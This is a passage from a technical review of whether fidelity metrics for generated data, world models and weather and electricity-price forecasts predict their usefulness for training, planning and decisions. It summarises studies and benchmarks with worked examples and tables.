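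Real images from another region can serve as a further check, because they differ from the training set much as generated images do. In the land-cover study, models trained on European images had an F1 score of 83.0 in Europe, 66.2 in California and Nevada, and 58.3 in South Korea. The FID between training and test images rose as F1 fell, from 0.4 to 20.4 to 41.6. People rated the Korean images as more realistic than the American ones, so FID predicted F1 better than human ratings did here.

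Fidelity metrics also predict utility better when the generators being compared are of the same type. Ravuri and Vinyals mention earlier work on smaller GANs in which classifiers improved as FID did. They found a disagreement between FID and classifier performance when they compared a GAN with likelihood-based models. Using generators of the same type isn't sufficient, however, as the StyleGAN3 checkpoints show. Preprocessing can matter as well. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes Pritam and Jain's comparison of a GAN and a diffusion model on more than 14,000 skin images. Adding generated images raised F1 by 8% to 15%, depending partly on preprocessing choices that barely changed the fidelity scores.

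The most dependable metrics measured what the task uses. For logistic regression, that was the relation between columns, and for the edited images it was the direction that separates the two classes. In the extreme case, the metric measures performance on the task itself. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating data with privacy guarantees, describes methods that build a table to answer a fixed list of queries. The table's errors on those queries can then measure both fidelity and utility.

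A developer who has a definite task can often train a model on the generated data and test it on that task. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals could train an ImageNet classifier on generated images and test it in ten hours for about $15, or in 45 minutes for about $85. A developer without a definite task can't run this test, and also has the hardest time choosing a metric that measures the right thing.

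## Studies that plan or act with a learned simulator

Unlike a classifier trained on images generated beforehand, an agent that plans with a world model relies on the model at every step. Each prediction affects what the agent does and therefore which situation comes next. Small prediction errors can add up to a much larger loss than the bound of 2dR allows for one decision, though some large errors do no harm.

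### How an agent uses a world model

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests world models in a loop that is typical of the field. The agent has a goal and a view of its surroundings. A proposal policy suggests several plans, each a short sequence of moves. The world model predicts what the agent would see after each plan, and a scoring rule rates these predictions against the goal and picks one plan. The agent carries out all or the first part of that plan, observes what actually happens, and repeats the process from its new view.

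The world model only needs to rank the plans correctly. If it made every route to the kitchen look one metre too short, the agent would still take the shortest one. The result also depends on the other parts of the loop, such as the scoring rule that Singh changed in the maze experiment.

### Why searching makes errors worse

A plan can have a high predicted value because it is good or because the model's prediction is too high, and a planner that picks the highest prediction does not distinguish these cases. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and the model predicts this exactly. All the other plans are worth 8, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner simulates five of these other plans, there is an 11% chance that at least one has a higher predicted value than the good plan. With 100, the chance is 90%. With 10,000, it is practically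 certain, and the chosen plan has a predicted value of almost 12 but is worth 8.

The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so no score of its predictions would reveal the difference. Large searches are common. According to *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, planners that sample candidate plans simulate about 10,000 of them for every step the agent takes. But similar plans tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually weaker than in this example.

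*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an optimiser to find the policy with the highest predicted return under the model, running that policy in the real environment, and subtracting its real return from the predicted one. In the example, this "exploitability gap" is almost 4. Testing the model on policies chosen in advance would miss the gap, because the optimiser can find situations that none of those policies reach.

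### How errors build up over steps

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), limits how wrong a model can be about a long run of actions. Let J be the total reward that a fixed policy can expect over H steps, and let R be the range of the reward at a single step. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one, over all states and actions. Then

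$$\left|J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{real}}\right|\le\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,dR$$

Each step moves at most a further share d of the probability to the wrong states, so after t steps the predicted and real distributions differ by at most td. The expected reward at step t is therefore off by at most tdR, and summing over the steps gives the formula. A planner that acts optimally under the model has a regret of at most twice this bound.

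Because the error grows with the square of the number of steps, a model can predict one step almost perfectly and still be useless for long plans. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays on its feet, up to 200 steps, and has a 1% chance of falling at each step. A model that never predicts a fall is right at 99% of steps, but it predicts a total reward of 200 when the real average is about 87. With a 0.1% chance of falling, the real average is about 181.

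Agents limit this build-up by planning a short way ahead and then planning again from a real observation. The bound is 300dR for a 25-step plan, compared with 19,900dR for a 200-step plan. However, a short plan leaves out rewards that come later.

### Errors that don't affect the plan

A planner uses a predicted state only to work out how much reward can still follow from it, called the state's value. If a model gives the right immediate reward and the right average value of the next state for every action in every state, planning with it leads to the best policy, whatever else the model gets wrong. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent to the real environment.

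For example, an action might lead to room B or room C with equal probability, where room B has a value of 2 and room C has a value of 8. A model that always predicts room A, which has a value of 5, is always wrong about where the agent ends up. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, so the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. But the model still gives the action its correct average value of 5, so the planner makes the right choice.

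Errors of appearance are a more common case. If a delivery robot's camera has a television in view, a model that predicts grey where the film should be has a large pixel error but can still predict the robot's route perfectly. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is trained to predict rewards, values and moves without having to reproduce the board. Yu and colleagues point to newer models, such as V-JEPA 2, that predict abstract features instead of images and are still useful for planning.

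Value equivalence differs from the collapse that Min and colleagues observed, because a collapsed model gives every state the same value and can't be used to tell good actions from bad ones.

A value-equivalent model is also specific to its task. If the robot's job changes to reporting what is on television, the grey screen becomes a serious error. This is an argument for fidelity when future tasks are unknown.

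### Likelihood and reward

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem now usually called objective mismatch, which is optimising a model's likelihood in the hope of improving reward. The agents it studied collect data, fit a model that predicts the next state, and plan with that model. Fitting maximises the likelihood of the next state, while planning maximises reward.

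They used two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole for 200 steps, and in half-cheetah, it makes a two-legged body run for 1,000 steps. They gathered 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, measured the average reward over ten trials with each model, and compared it with the model's likelihood on three kinds of data:

- **Expert data** came from very successful runs.
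- **On-policy data** came from the learning agent's own runs.
- **Whole-space data** covered all combinations of state and action, including many that a competent agent would never meet.

On expert data, agents using models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though there were many exceptions. The relation weakened as the data covered more of the space, and data covering the whole space showed no clear trend. This fits the theory, because errors in situations that the agent never meets can't affect its reward. The same models can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether fidelity predicts utility, depending on the data used to score them.

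Likelihood correlated somewhat better with reward when Lambert and colleagues computed it on whole runs instead of on randomly mixed single steps. A planner relies on sequences of predictions, and one outlier can dominate the score of a random batch.

Lambert and colleagues also tracked prediction error and reward during training. For cartpole models that predict a distribution, error on held-out data was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data, but reward had peaked much earlier and then declined. Choosing the version with the lowest error, which is the usual practice, would have produced a worse controller.

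They also altered a cartpole model on purpose, adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the agent's reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked almost the same as before, apart from a spike at one moment. Ordinary training does not search for such models, so the experiment shows only that they exist close to good ones. The 3,400 models from ordinary training are better evidence of how loosely likelihood and reward are related in practice.

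A possible remedy is to give the simulator's errors near the best run more weight in training. This improved the agent's performance on cartpole when data sets were small, but it requires knowing the best run in advance. Reward fell when the training data stayed too close to that run, because the simulator's predictions were unreliable in situations the agent reached after a small mistake.

### An error measure that pointed backwards

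In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) report a case in which a worse model went with a larger benefit. Their model is a network of learned influences, such as the effect of the pole's angle now on its speed a moment later. They trained their system on cartpole with ten random seeds and, for each run, measured the model's one-step error and how well it had recovered the true influences. They compared both with the control gain, the system's reward minus that of the simpler controller it extends.

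| Measure of the model | Correlation with control gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error (lower is better) | +0.71 | 0.02 |
| Recovery of true influences (higher is better) | −0.15 | 0.67 |

The one-step error correlated positively with the gain, although a useful error measure would correlate negatively. The correlation is still about 0.64 without the run that had the largest error.

But the paper warns against reading this correlation as causal. Its system follows the model's advice only when it matches the action the controller already prefers, so the advice cannot change the action in these tests. The differences in reward come from the controller, which averages three copies of a network, while the simpler controller uses one. The system's average gain was close to zero (−12, with a 95% interval from −102 to 78), so the correlation mostly reflects luck in training.

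How the error is scaled may explain part of the link. Zhang and colleagues divide the squared error by how much the states vary. A controller that keeps the pole almost still produces states that hardly vary, which could make the scaled error large when control is good. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They also found that not planning can be the right decision. On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, forcing the agent to follow the planner scored 34 to 54 points worse than using the controller alone. The final system never planned on this task, which they credit to a check on the model's prediction error. But their rules also switch planning off for every task with more than two actions, and they trained no model of this kind for the pendulum in the final runs, so the ten runs don't show that the error check would have caught the problem.

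### Four tasks for video generators

World-in-World brings the question to large video generators, which produce convincing scenes but were mostly built to make videos from text. Its tasks are:

- **Active recognition:** moving around to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle (551 episodes).
- **Image-goal navigation:** reaching the place where a given photograph was taken (144 episodes).
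- **Question answering:** exploring a building to answer a question about it (184 questions).
- **Manipulation:** moving objects with a robot arm (four tasks with 50 episodes each).

All of them take place in conventional simulators, which supply the true outcome of each action. An agent that used a vision-language model without a world model succeeded in 50.27% of recognition episodes, while agents with world models succeeded in 55.35% to 64.79%.

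Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared recognition success with two scores of the generated views. The visual score averages the outputs of two programs that predict how people would rate an image. Models with high visual scores often did no better than models with lower ones. Success was positively related to the other score, which they call controllability. They conclude that control over a model's output matters more than the output's visual quality.

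The controllability score is also a fidelity metric. It is 1 minus LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a trained network's features, computed here between the predicted view and the true view after the same action. The visual score doesn't use the true view. The controllability score predicts success better, which is evidence against judging world models by how attractive their images are, but not against measuring prediction error.

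The researchers also trained several generators further on recordings of actions and the resulting views. Wan2.1's recognition score rose from 58.26% to 62.61%, a gain of 24 episodes out of 551. All six models trained this way improved. However, they also received a wider, panoramic view as input. A further test separates the effects of the two changes for four of the models.

| Model | Off the shelf | Extra training, ordinary view | Extra training, panoramic view |
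|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 58.26% | 62.25% | 62.61% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.35% | 58.98% | 60.25% |
| Wan2.2 (small version) | 55.35% | 57.16% | 56.26% |
| SVD | 57.71% | 57.89% | 60.98% |

For Wan2.1, almost all of the gain came from the action data. For SVD, almost all of it came from the panoramic view.

Runway Gen4, a commercial generator, had the highest recognition score, 64.79%. It had no extra training on action data, and the agent steered it by describing moves in text. Its lead over Wan2.1 is only 12 episodes, but it shows that this task doesn't require fine control. To recognise a half-hidden chair, an agent may only need a plausible picture of the chair from roughly the right side. Runway Gen4 has no score for navigation, where a wrong distance or angle would probably matter more.

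Across the 16 open models with both scores, success in recognition and success in navigation have a correlation of about 0.86, so a test on one task is a good guide to the other. In manipulation, the best world model raised a vision-language policy's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more episodes out of 200. Predicting how a gripper pushes an object is harder than predicting how a room looks from two steps ahead.

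The proposal policy also made a large difference. In navigation, Wan2.1 with extra training reached 45.14% when a vision-language model proposed the plans and 22.92% when simple fixed rules did. In manipulation, SVD with extra training added 20.7 points to a weak policy and 2 points to a stronger one. The usefulness of a world model therefore depends partly on how capable the agent is without it.

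Simulating 11 futures per episode instead of 3 raised the agent's recognition with SVD from 53.36% to 60.98%. This benefit from more search is consistent with the example of 10,000 overrated plans, because these searches were very small and a competent policy had already removed most of the absurd plans.

### Fourteen models for robot arms

WorldArena, from February 2026, tests 14 world models on two-armed robot tasks. Shang and colleagues scored the models' videos on 16 metrics and averaged them into one number, EWMScore. The metrics include sharpness, visual appeal, amount of motion, stability of objects, accuracy of depth, and how closely the arm follows its true path. Each counts equally, whether or not a planner depends on it. The action following metric measures how much the videos differ when the instructions differ, but not whether the differences are correct.

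The composite score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the videos' value as training data for a robot policy, and 0.360 with success in planning. The planning figure is very uncertain because it is based on only six models. A score that agrees with human ratings doesn't necessarily predict usefulness for robots. The two models with the highest human ratings, the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, were not included in the robot tests.

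The value of generated demonstrations as training data also varied by task, and for RoboMaster it varied too much for a single number to describe. Shang and colleagues trained a robot policy on 25 generated demonstrations per task. For ringing a bell, demonstrations from the models RoboMaster and WoW led to success rates of 68% and 71%, slightly better than the 66% from real data. For adjusting a bottle, RoboMaster's demonstrations led to a success rate of only 7%, compared with 77% from real data.

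### Simulators as judges and training grounds

Testing robot policies on real machines is slow, so developers would like to use a world model to find the best one. A world model is useful for this if it ranks policies in the same order as real tests would. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of one policy on between 10% and 100% of the data, ran each inside a world model, and had a vision-language model decide whether the robot had succeeded. They then compared the success rates with those in a physics simulator.

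The two sets of rates agreed closely for CtrlWorld but much less for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Both world models overestimated success, which Shang and colleagues attribute partly to training on successful runs. Neither model is better on every fidelity metric. The version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 that accepts robot actions has sharper images (0.45 against 0.35) and a slightly closer match in feature distribution, the metric most like FID. CtrlWorld is better at depth and has a much more accurate arm path (0.48 against 0.29). Two models are too few to establish a rule, but arm path is the metric one would expect to matter when judging whether a policy succeeds.

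*GigaWorld-1* (2026) focuses on using world models to evaluate policies. Its benchmark, WMBench, covers seven world models, eight manipulation tasks and more than 324,000 simulated runs, and its main metric measures agreement with real-world policy results. The GigaWorld-1 model, trained on over 12,000 hours of data, improves on strong earlier models by 14.9% on that metric. The paper also reports that the reliability of a model's evaluations depends on its action representation, memory and training data.

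The developers also supply GigaWorld-1 as the baseline for a challenge at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. According to GigaAI's guide, one part of the challenge uses a different kind of score, which compares generated videos with true ones, using actions recorded from human operators over 300 to 1,000 steps. Recordings this long do expose the build-up of errors. But the operators do the task competently, so the score doesn't show how the model responds to a poor policy, and evaluating policies requires identifying the poor ones.

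Reka's benchmark avoids this by letting a policy act on what the model predicts. A trained, frozen policy runs twice. Its actions take effect in the real environment both times, but it receives real images in the first run and only the model's predicted images in the second. The score, return retention, is the second run's reward divided by the first's. If a policy earns 200 with real images and 150 with predicted ones, retention is 0.75.

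Freezing the policy has two advantages. No planner searches for plans that the model overrates, and the policy can't learn to avoid situations that the model gets wrong, as it might if it had trained inside the model. These are also limits for a developer who wants to train or plan inside a world model, and who therefore needs to know what happens when an optimiser exploits the model's errors.

In *WorldArena 2.0* (May 2026), Shang, Tang and colleagues took a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning inside each of seven world models. They then measured the results in a physics simulator.

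| Where the policy trained further | Ringing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| IRASim | 53.13% | 61.33% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 (action version) | 67.38% | 63.48% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.53% | 70.70% |
| WoVR | 75.00% | 67.19% |
| The physics simulator itself | 87.30% | 78.90% |

Every world model helped, and the best came fairly close to the simulator. The paper attributes the small gains from IRASim and two other models to poor video quality, but its own video tests only partly support this. IRASim produced less sharp images than Cosmos-Predict 2.5 but scored higher on arm path, depth and feature distribution. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because the reinforcement-learning experiment had its own training data.

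The figures in the table come from runs in which a small trained network judged success and supplied the reward. When a general vision-language model did this instead, the policy trained in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 rang the bell in 54.10% of attempts, down 13 percentage points. That drop is almost as large as the gap between Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and IRASim.

The same benchmark includes a small test of touch, in which models predict what a robot's fingertips will feel. Wan2.2 had the most accurate predictions and inserted a cable connector in every attempt, but it never lifted a bottle. A standard policy with no world model lifted the bottle 80% of the time. Of the other two models, Vidar had slightly better pixel error and inserted the connector in 70% of attempts, while Genie Envisioner had much better structural similarity and never inserted it. Pixel error therefore ranked these two models correctly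 on the connector task, and structural similarity ranked them in the wrong order.

### Grading the tests

Yu and colleagues reviewed dozens of world-model papers and found that many support strong claims with weak evidence. Typically, such a paper describes its model as useful for control but measures only video quality. They propose eight levels of evaluation, ordered by how directly each relates to decisions.

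| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look real? | FID, image quality |
| L1 | Does it match recorded events? | Pixel or perceptual error |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| L3 | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Depth, contact, object permanence |
| L4 | Does a different action have the right effect? | Comparison of outcomes from one starting point |
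| L5 | Does the model predict reward or success correctly? | Error in predicted reward |
| L6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real success rates |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Gain in success, regret |

L4 is the important boundary because a model can do well at L0 to L3 by continuing a scene in the most likely way and ignoring the action. An agent choosing between turning left and turning right needs to know how the outcomes differ. Ideally, a tester measures this difference by resetting the environment to the same state and trying each action, which is simple in a simulator but difficult on a real robot, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

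They recommend that researchers report results for every level instead of an average, and state in advance which tasks, policies and planning length a model is for. If a leaderboard needs a single number, a model should first have to pass L4, L5 and L6, and good scores on L0 to L3 shouldn't make up for failing any of them. EWMScore averages sharpness with arm path, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on the other.

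Yu and colleagues argue for the order of the levels but ran no experiment to check whether a score at L4 predicts success better than one at L1. They accept that the lower levels may be good proxies in some settings, and object only to assuming so without a test. They also note that a model can score modestly on L0 and L1 and still be useful at L7. L7 results depend on the planner, the reward and the starting policy as well as the model. For example, changing the judge of success in WorldArena 2.0 lowered the result by 13 points. Yu and colleagues therefore want L7 results reported alongside results from L4 to L6.

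### From simulators to real robots

Almost all the success rates in this field come from conventional simulators, and Yu and colleagues accept a trusted simulator as a substitute for reality. WorldArena 2.0 tests this substitution by running six world models on two simulated platforms, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and on a real two-armed robot that poured water and wiped a table. The models both generated training data and acted as planners.

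| Platforms compared | Rank correlation of task success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin and LIBERO | 0.771 | 0.072 |
| LIBERO and the real robot | 0.522 | 0.288 |
| RoboTwin and the real robot | 0.348 | 0.499 |

With six models, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but the estimates suggest that success in one simulator predicts success in another better than it predicts success in reality. Most scores on real tasks were zero, and no model scored above 40% on a real task as a source of training data or above 50% as a planner.

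Across 12 models, the correlation between rankings in the RoboTwin simulator and on the real robot was 0.811 for physics metrics, 0.420 for visual quality and −0.273 for content consistency. A developer can therefore use simulated videos to predict which models are likely to produce physically accurate videos of a real robot, but these correlations don't show whether those models will also control the robot better.

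As a rough check, the six models can be ranked by the accuracy of the arm's path and by average planning success, using the published scores. The Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is −0.66 on RoboTwin, −0.43 on LIBERO and +0.71 on the real robot. On the real robot, the most important case, models with more accurate arm paths tended to plan better. But all the real-robot success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per task, so one or two lucky attempts could change the order.

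## Studies that replay past forecasts through decision problems

An accurate forecast isn't always useful to the people who receive it. In his 1993 essay *What Is a Good Forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, or how closely it matches what happened, from its value, or what people gain by acting on it. In his terms, fidelity metrics measure quality and downstream utility is value.

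Archived forecasts let researchers measure a model's fidelity and its downstream utility on the same days. They choose a cost function, find the cheapest action according to each past forecast, and calculate what that action would have cost given the weather or price that followed. They then compare each model's total cost with its fidelity score. A replay uses outcomes that really occurred, unlike a test inside a learned simulator, and is easy to repeat for another model or another kind of user.

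A replay assumes that the action doesn't change the outcome. Covering an orchard doesn't change the night's temperature, and a small battery barely affects the price of electricity. But a replay would be misleading for a fishery, where this year's catch affects next year's stock. A replay also assumes that people trust the forecast and always pick the action with the lowest expected cost, which real users often don't do.

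### Relative economic value

Weather researchers have a standard replay for yes-or-no decisions. A user can pay C to prepare for an event, such as a storm, or risk a loss L if it comes without preparation. Relative economic value (REV) places the user's average expense with a forecast, E, on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

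E_climate is the expense of a user who knows only how often the event happens and so either always prepares or never does. E_perfect is the expense of a user who prepares exactly when the event is coming. A forecast with a REV of 0 is no better than knowing how often the event happens, and a perfect forecast has a REV of 1.

In the earlier tent example, a tent costs 1, rain without one costs 10, and it rains on 12.5% of days. A planner who knows only this frequency always rents a tent and pays 1 a day, while one with perfect foresight pays an average of 0.125. Model B, which had the worst squared error, led to an average expense of 0.75, so its REV is 0.25/0.875, or 0.29. Model A, which had the best squared error, led to an average expense of 1.25, so its REV is −0.29. The planner using model B makes the best choices that the true chances of rain allow, so even a perfect forecast of those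 chances would have a REV of 0.29. A REV far below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad.

When the tent costs 3, model B's REV falls to −0.57 and model A's rises to 0. Researchers therefore plot REV against C/L. The curve usually peaks where C/L equals the event's frequency, because always preparing and never preparing cost those users the same, so knowing the long-run frequency doesn't help them choose.

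*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) used REV to compare two of Google DeepMind's weather models on forecasts for 2023. FGN, the newer model, was trained to minimise CRPS directly, while GenCast is a diffusion model. FGN had the better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. It also had a higher REV for winds so strong that they occur less than 0.01% of the time, but the two models had about the same REV for equally rare heat. For forecasts of where tropical cyclones would pass, up to five days ahead, FGN had a higher REV for almost every kind of user who could benefit from either model.

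CRPS and REV don't contradict each other in these comparisons, but a clear lead on CRPS brought no visible gain to users who prepare for extreme heat. Such heat is so rare that it has almost no influence on CRPS, and the same is true of the very low winds that concern some grid operators.

A modest improvement in fidelity can also come with a large gain in value. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) added random variation to Aardvark Weather, a model that issues a single forecast, so that it produced many. At ten days ahead, the average of those forecasts had an RMSE 13.6% lower than the original's. For values in the top or bottom tenth of the local range, the maximum REV was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the original. RMSE measures only the error of the average forecast. A user with cheap protection wants to act on a 10% chance and a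 user with expensive protection on an 80% chance, but a single forecast doesn't distinguish a 10% chance from an 80% chance.

REV can also be misleading if the model forecasts the wrong quantity. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* that many users act on a daily minimum or maximum, while most AI models forecast the weather at fixed times. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 2 °C at midnight and 0.5 °C at 6 a.m., but the temperature dips to −1 °C at 4 a.m. The lowest forecast value is 0.5 °C, so a farmer would not expect frost, even though both forecasts are exactly right. Taking the lowest of several correct forecasts at fixed times can only overestimate the true minimum, never underestimate it. Rauba and colleagues work for the forecasting company Salient, and their model,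 GEM-2, forecasts daily extremes directly. They report that its economic value matches or beats the best available.

### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig compared two models with nearly equal conventional scores, whereas in each of the comparisons above one model had better fidelity scores than the other. The two models were ArchesWeatherGen (Arches), a diffusion model trained on past weather, and the physics-based ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs every day. For each start date in 2021, each model supplied 50 alternative forecasts of up to 15 days.

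The researchers searched for real cost functions for weather decisions and found none, perhaps because companies and governments keep them private. They therefore designed three tasks for Europe:

- **Frost protection.** A farmer decides whether to protect plants. The plants die at or below a threshold θ, which ranges from −4 to 4 °C, and are safe from θ + 3 °C upwards. In between, the damage changes in a straight line. A missed frost costs 10r and unnecessary protection costs 10(1 − r), where r is between 0 and 1.
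- **Heat protection.** A public authority decides whether to protect vulnerable people. The cost function has the same form, with thresholds from 30 to 38 °C.
- **Wind power.** The operator of an offshore wind farm promises in advance to deliver 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of capacity, or turns the turbines off. Promising more brings more income, but any shortfall carries a penalty.

For example, let θ be 0 and r be 0.6. A missed frost then costs 6 and unnecessary protection costs 4. A farmer who knew the temperature exactly would protect below 1.8 °C, where protecting and not protecting cost the same. This threshold is θ + 3r, so changing either θ or r changes the temperatures around which the forecast has to be right.

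The models' CRPS for temperature was close at most lead times and practically the same at 15 days. Their costs differed much more.

| Task | Lead time | Arches compared with the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, low thresholds | 15 days | Costs up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high thresholds | 15 days | Costs up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high thresholds | 10 days | Costs up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | All | Costs slightly lower |

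A grower of hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, would do better with Arches, and a grower of sensitive plants would do better with the physics-based ensemble. The results also depended on location. In the heat task, Arches did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, where many places never got hot enough to justify protection under either model.

A model that is systematically too warm or too cold could produce such a pattern, because it would make one kind of mistake more often. Raeth and Ludwig consider this unlikely because they saw no such bias at the lead times with the largest differences, and the differences remained when the two kinds of mistake were penalized equally.

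For wind power, they suggest that rankings by cost differ little from rankings by CRPS because the operator can promise any level of output, and errors cost about the same at every level. CRPS also weights the whole range about evenly. But one day ahead, when most wind power is traded, the physics-based ensemble had the better CRPS while Arches led to slightly lower costs.

#### Decision calibration

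Raeth and Ludwig also tested whether users could rely on the forecasts to predict their own costs. A forecast has decision calibration if the cost a user expects, given the forecast and the action chosen, matches the cost the user incurs. The difference is the cost gap, the forecasting counterpart of the exploitability gap for planners in a world model. A wind farm operator might choose the right promise and still budget for a profit it doesn't make. REV doesn't measure the cost gap, and it covers only decisions about whether to prepare.

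For frost at 15 days, Arches had a cost gap up to 19% smaller at low thresholds and up to 15% larger at high ones. For heat at 10 days, its gap was up to 18% smaller. These figures broadly follow the ones for cost, but they are less reliable because the researchers calculated the gap separately for each forecast and then averaged the sizes of the gaps. They did this so that errors in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out, but it rewards overconfidence.

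Suppose that a missed frost and unnecessary protection each cost 5, and the true chance of frost is 30%. A farmer with the correct forecast leaves the plants uncovered and expects a cost of 1.5. The actual cost is 5 if there is frost and 0 otherwise, so the average gap between expected and actual cost is 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.1. An incorrect forecast of 0% leads to the same decision but has a smaller average gap of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Arches tended to have too little spread among its 50 forecasts, so this effect may explain some of its advantage on the cost gap. Users' actual costs don't have this flaw, because they form a proper score.

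#### How far the results go

The replay covers a single year and includes few cases of severe frost or heat to average. The largest differences come from comparisons across many thresholds and cost ratios, and the largest of many noisy comparisons tends to overstate the real difference. The cost functions are plausible, but no farmer or authority supplied them.

Raeth and Ludwig also checked the two models against different records of the weather. They compared the physics-based ensemble with the European centre's own operational analysis, and Arches with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which Arches had trained. This common convention avoids penalizing either model for small disagreements between the records. But a farmer's costs depend on one real temperature, so if the two records differ by half a degree near a threshold, costs will differ even if the forecasts are equally good.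 Alet and colleagues avoided this problem by checking both their models against the same record.

Each forecast value also covers an area about 165 kilometres from north to south, far larger than any orchard. The study is good evidence that two models with nearly equal CRPS can differ in value to particular users, but weaker evidence about which model a given user should choose.

### Electricity prices and batteries

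Electricity traders have clearer costs than farmers. In Europe's day-ahead markets, an auction sets the prices for every hour of the next day at once. The owner of a battery can buy in a cheap hour and sell in an expensive one, so a forecast's value is the profit from trading on it.

Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, replayed electricity prices from 2021 to 2025 in Germany, Poland and Spain. They tested nine versions of foundation models, which are networks trained on large and varied data sets, and did not train them further on electricity prices. They compared these with two models designed for forecasting electricity prices. The better of the two, DDNN, is a neural network that outputs a full distribution of prices for each hour.

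Each day, the simulated trader picks the pair of hours with the highest predicted profit for a battery that stores one megawatt-hour:

$$\text{profit}=0.95\,p_{\text{sell}}-\frac{p_{\text{buy}}}{0.95}-25$$

The factors of 0.95 account for losses in charging and discharging, and the 25 euros covers wear and other running costs. If the predicted prices are 20 and 80 euros, the predicted profit is about 30 euros. The trader trades only if the predicted profit is positive.

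In the simplest strategy, the trader accepts whatever prices the auction sets. In the others, the trader sets price limits using the forecast distribution. With a setting of 90%, the trader will buy at any price up to the forecast's 95th percentile and sell at any price down to its 5th percentile. With a setting of 50%, the limits are much stricter, at the 75th and 25th percentiles. If either price falls outside its limit, neither trade goes ahead. The results below are for Germany, with total profits in euros.

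| Model | MAE | CRPS | No price limits | Loose limits (90%) | Strict limits (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 9.15 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 9.33 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 85,416 |
| DDNN | 14.58 | 10.70 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 86,123 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 11.80 | 129,689 | 122,257 | 85,528 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 14.26 | 124,305 | 98,639 | 56,884 |
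| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 16.20 | 121,823 | 115,909 | 72,350 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 | 143,474 | – | – |

TabPFN-3 had the best CRPS in all three countries, and the best MAE and RMSE in two of them. Without price limits, it made the most profit in Poland, but TabPFN-TS-3 made the most in Germany and Spain. With strict limits, DDNN made the most in all three countries, though it never had the lowest error.

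Comparing only the best model under each measure makes the disagreement seem larger than it is. The published figures allow 11 models to be ranked by CRPS and by profit. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings, each with the best model first, is as follows.

| Country | No price limits | Loose limits (90%) | Strict limits (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Poland | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
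| Spain | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

These correlations are strong, and all of them would be unlikely by chance with 11 models, although several of the models belong to the same families. In every country, a trader without price limits who chose the model with the best CRPS would have earned at most 0.6% less than with the most profitable model. With strict limits, the trader would have earned about 6% less in Germany and Poland and 15% less in Spain.

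Large differences in fidelity often had small effects on profit. In Germany, Moirai-2's CRPS was 77% worse than TabPFN-3's, but its profit without limits was only 8% lower. To schedule the battery, a trader needs to know which hours will be cheap and which expensive, and even a poor model usually gets that right. Without limits, the best model in each country earned 83% to 93% of the profit possible with perfect foresight.

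Lipiecki and Weron note that their results cover three markets, one type of battery and one family of strategies. The training data for some of the foundation models may also have included prices from the test period. This can't be true of the TabPFN models, which were trained only on artificial data.

### A trading rule that rewards wrong forecasts

The trading rule may explain the weaker correlations under price limits. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) shows that a trader who sets limits from the forecast's percentiles can earn more with a forecast that has deliberately been made too uncertain.

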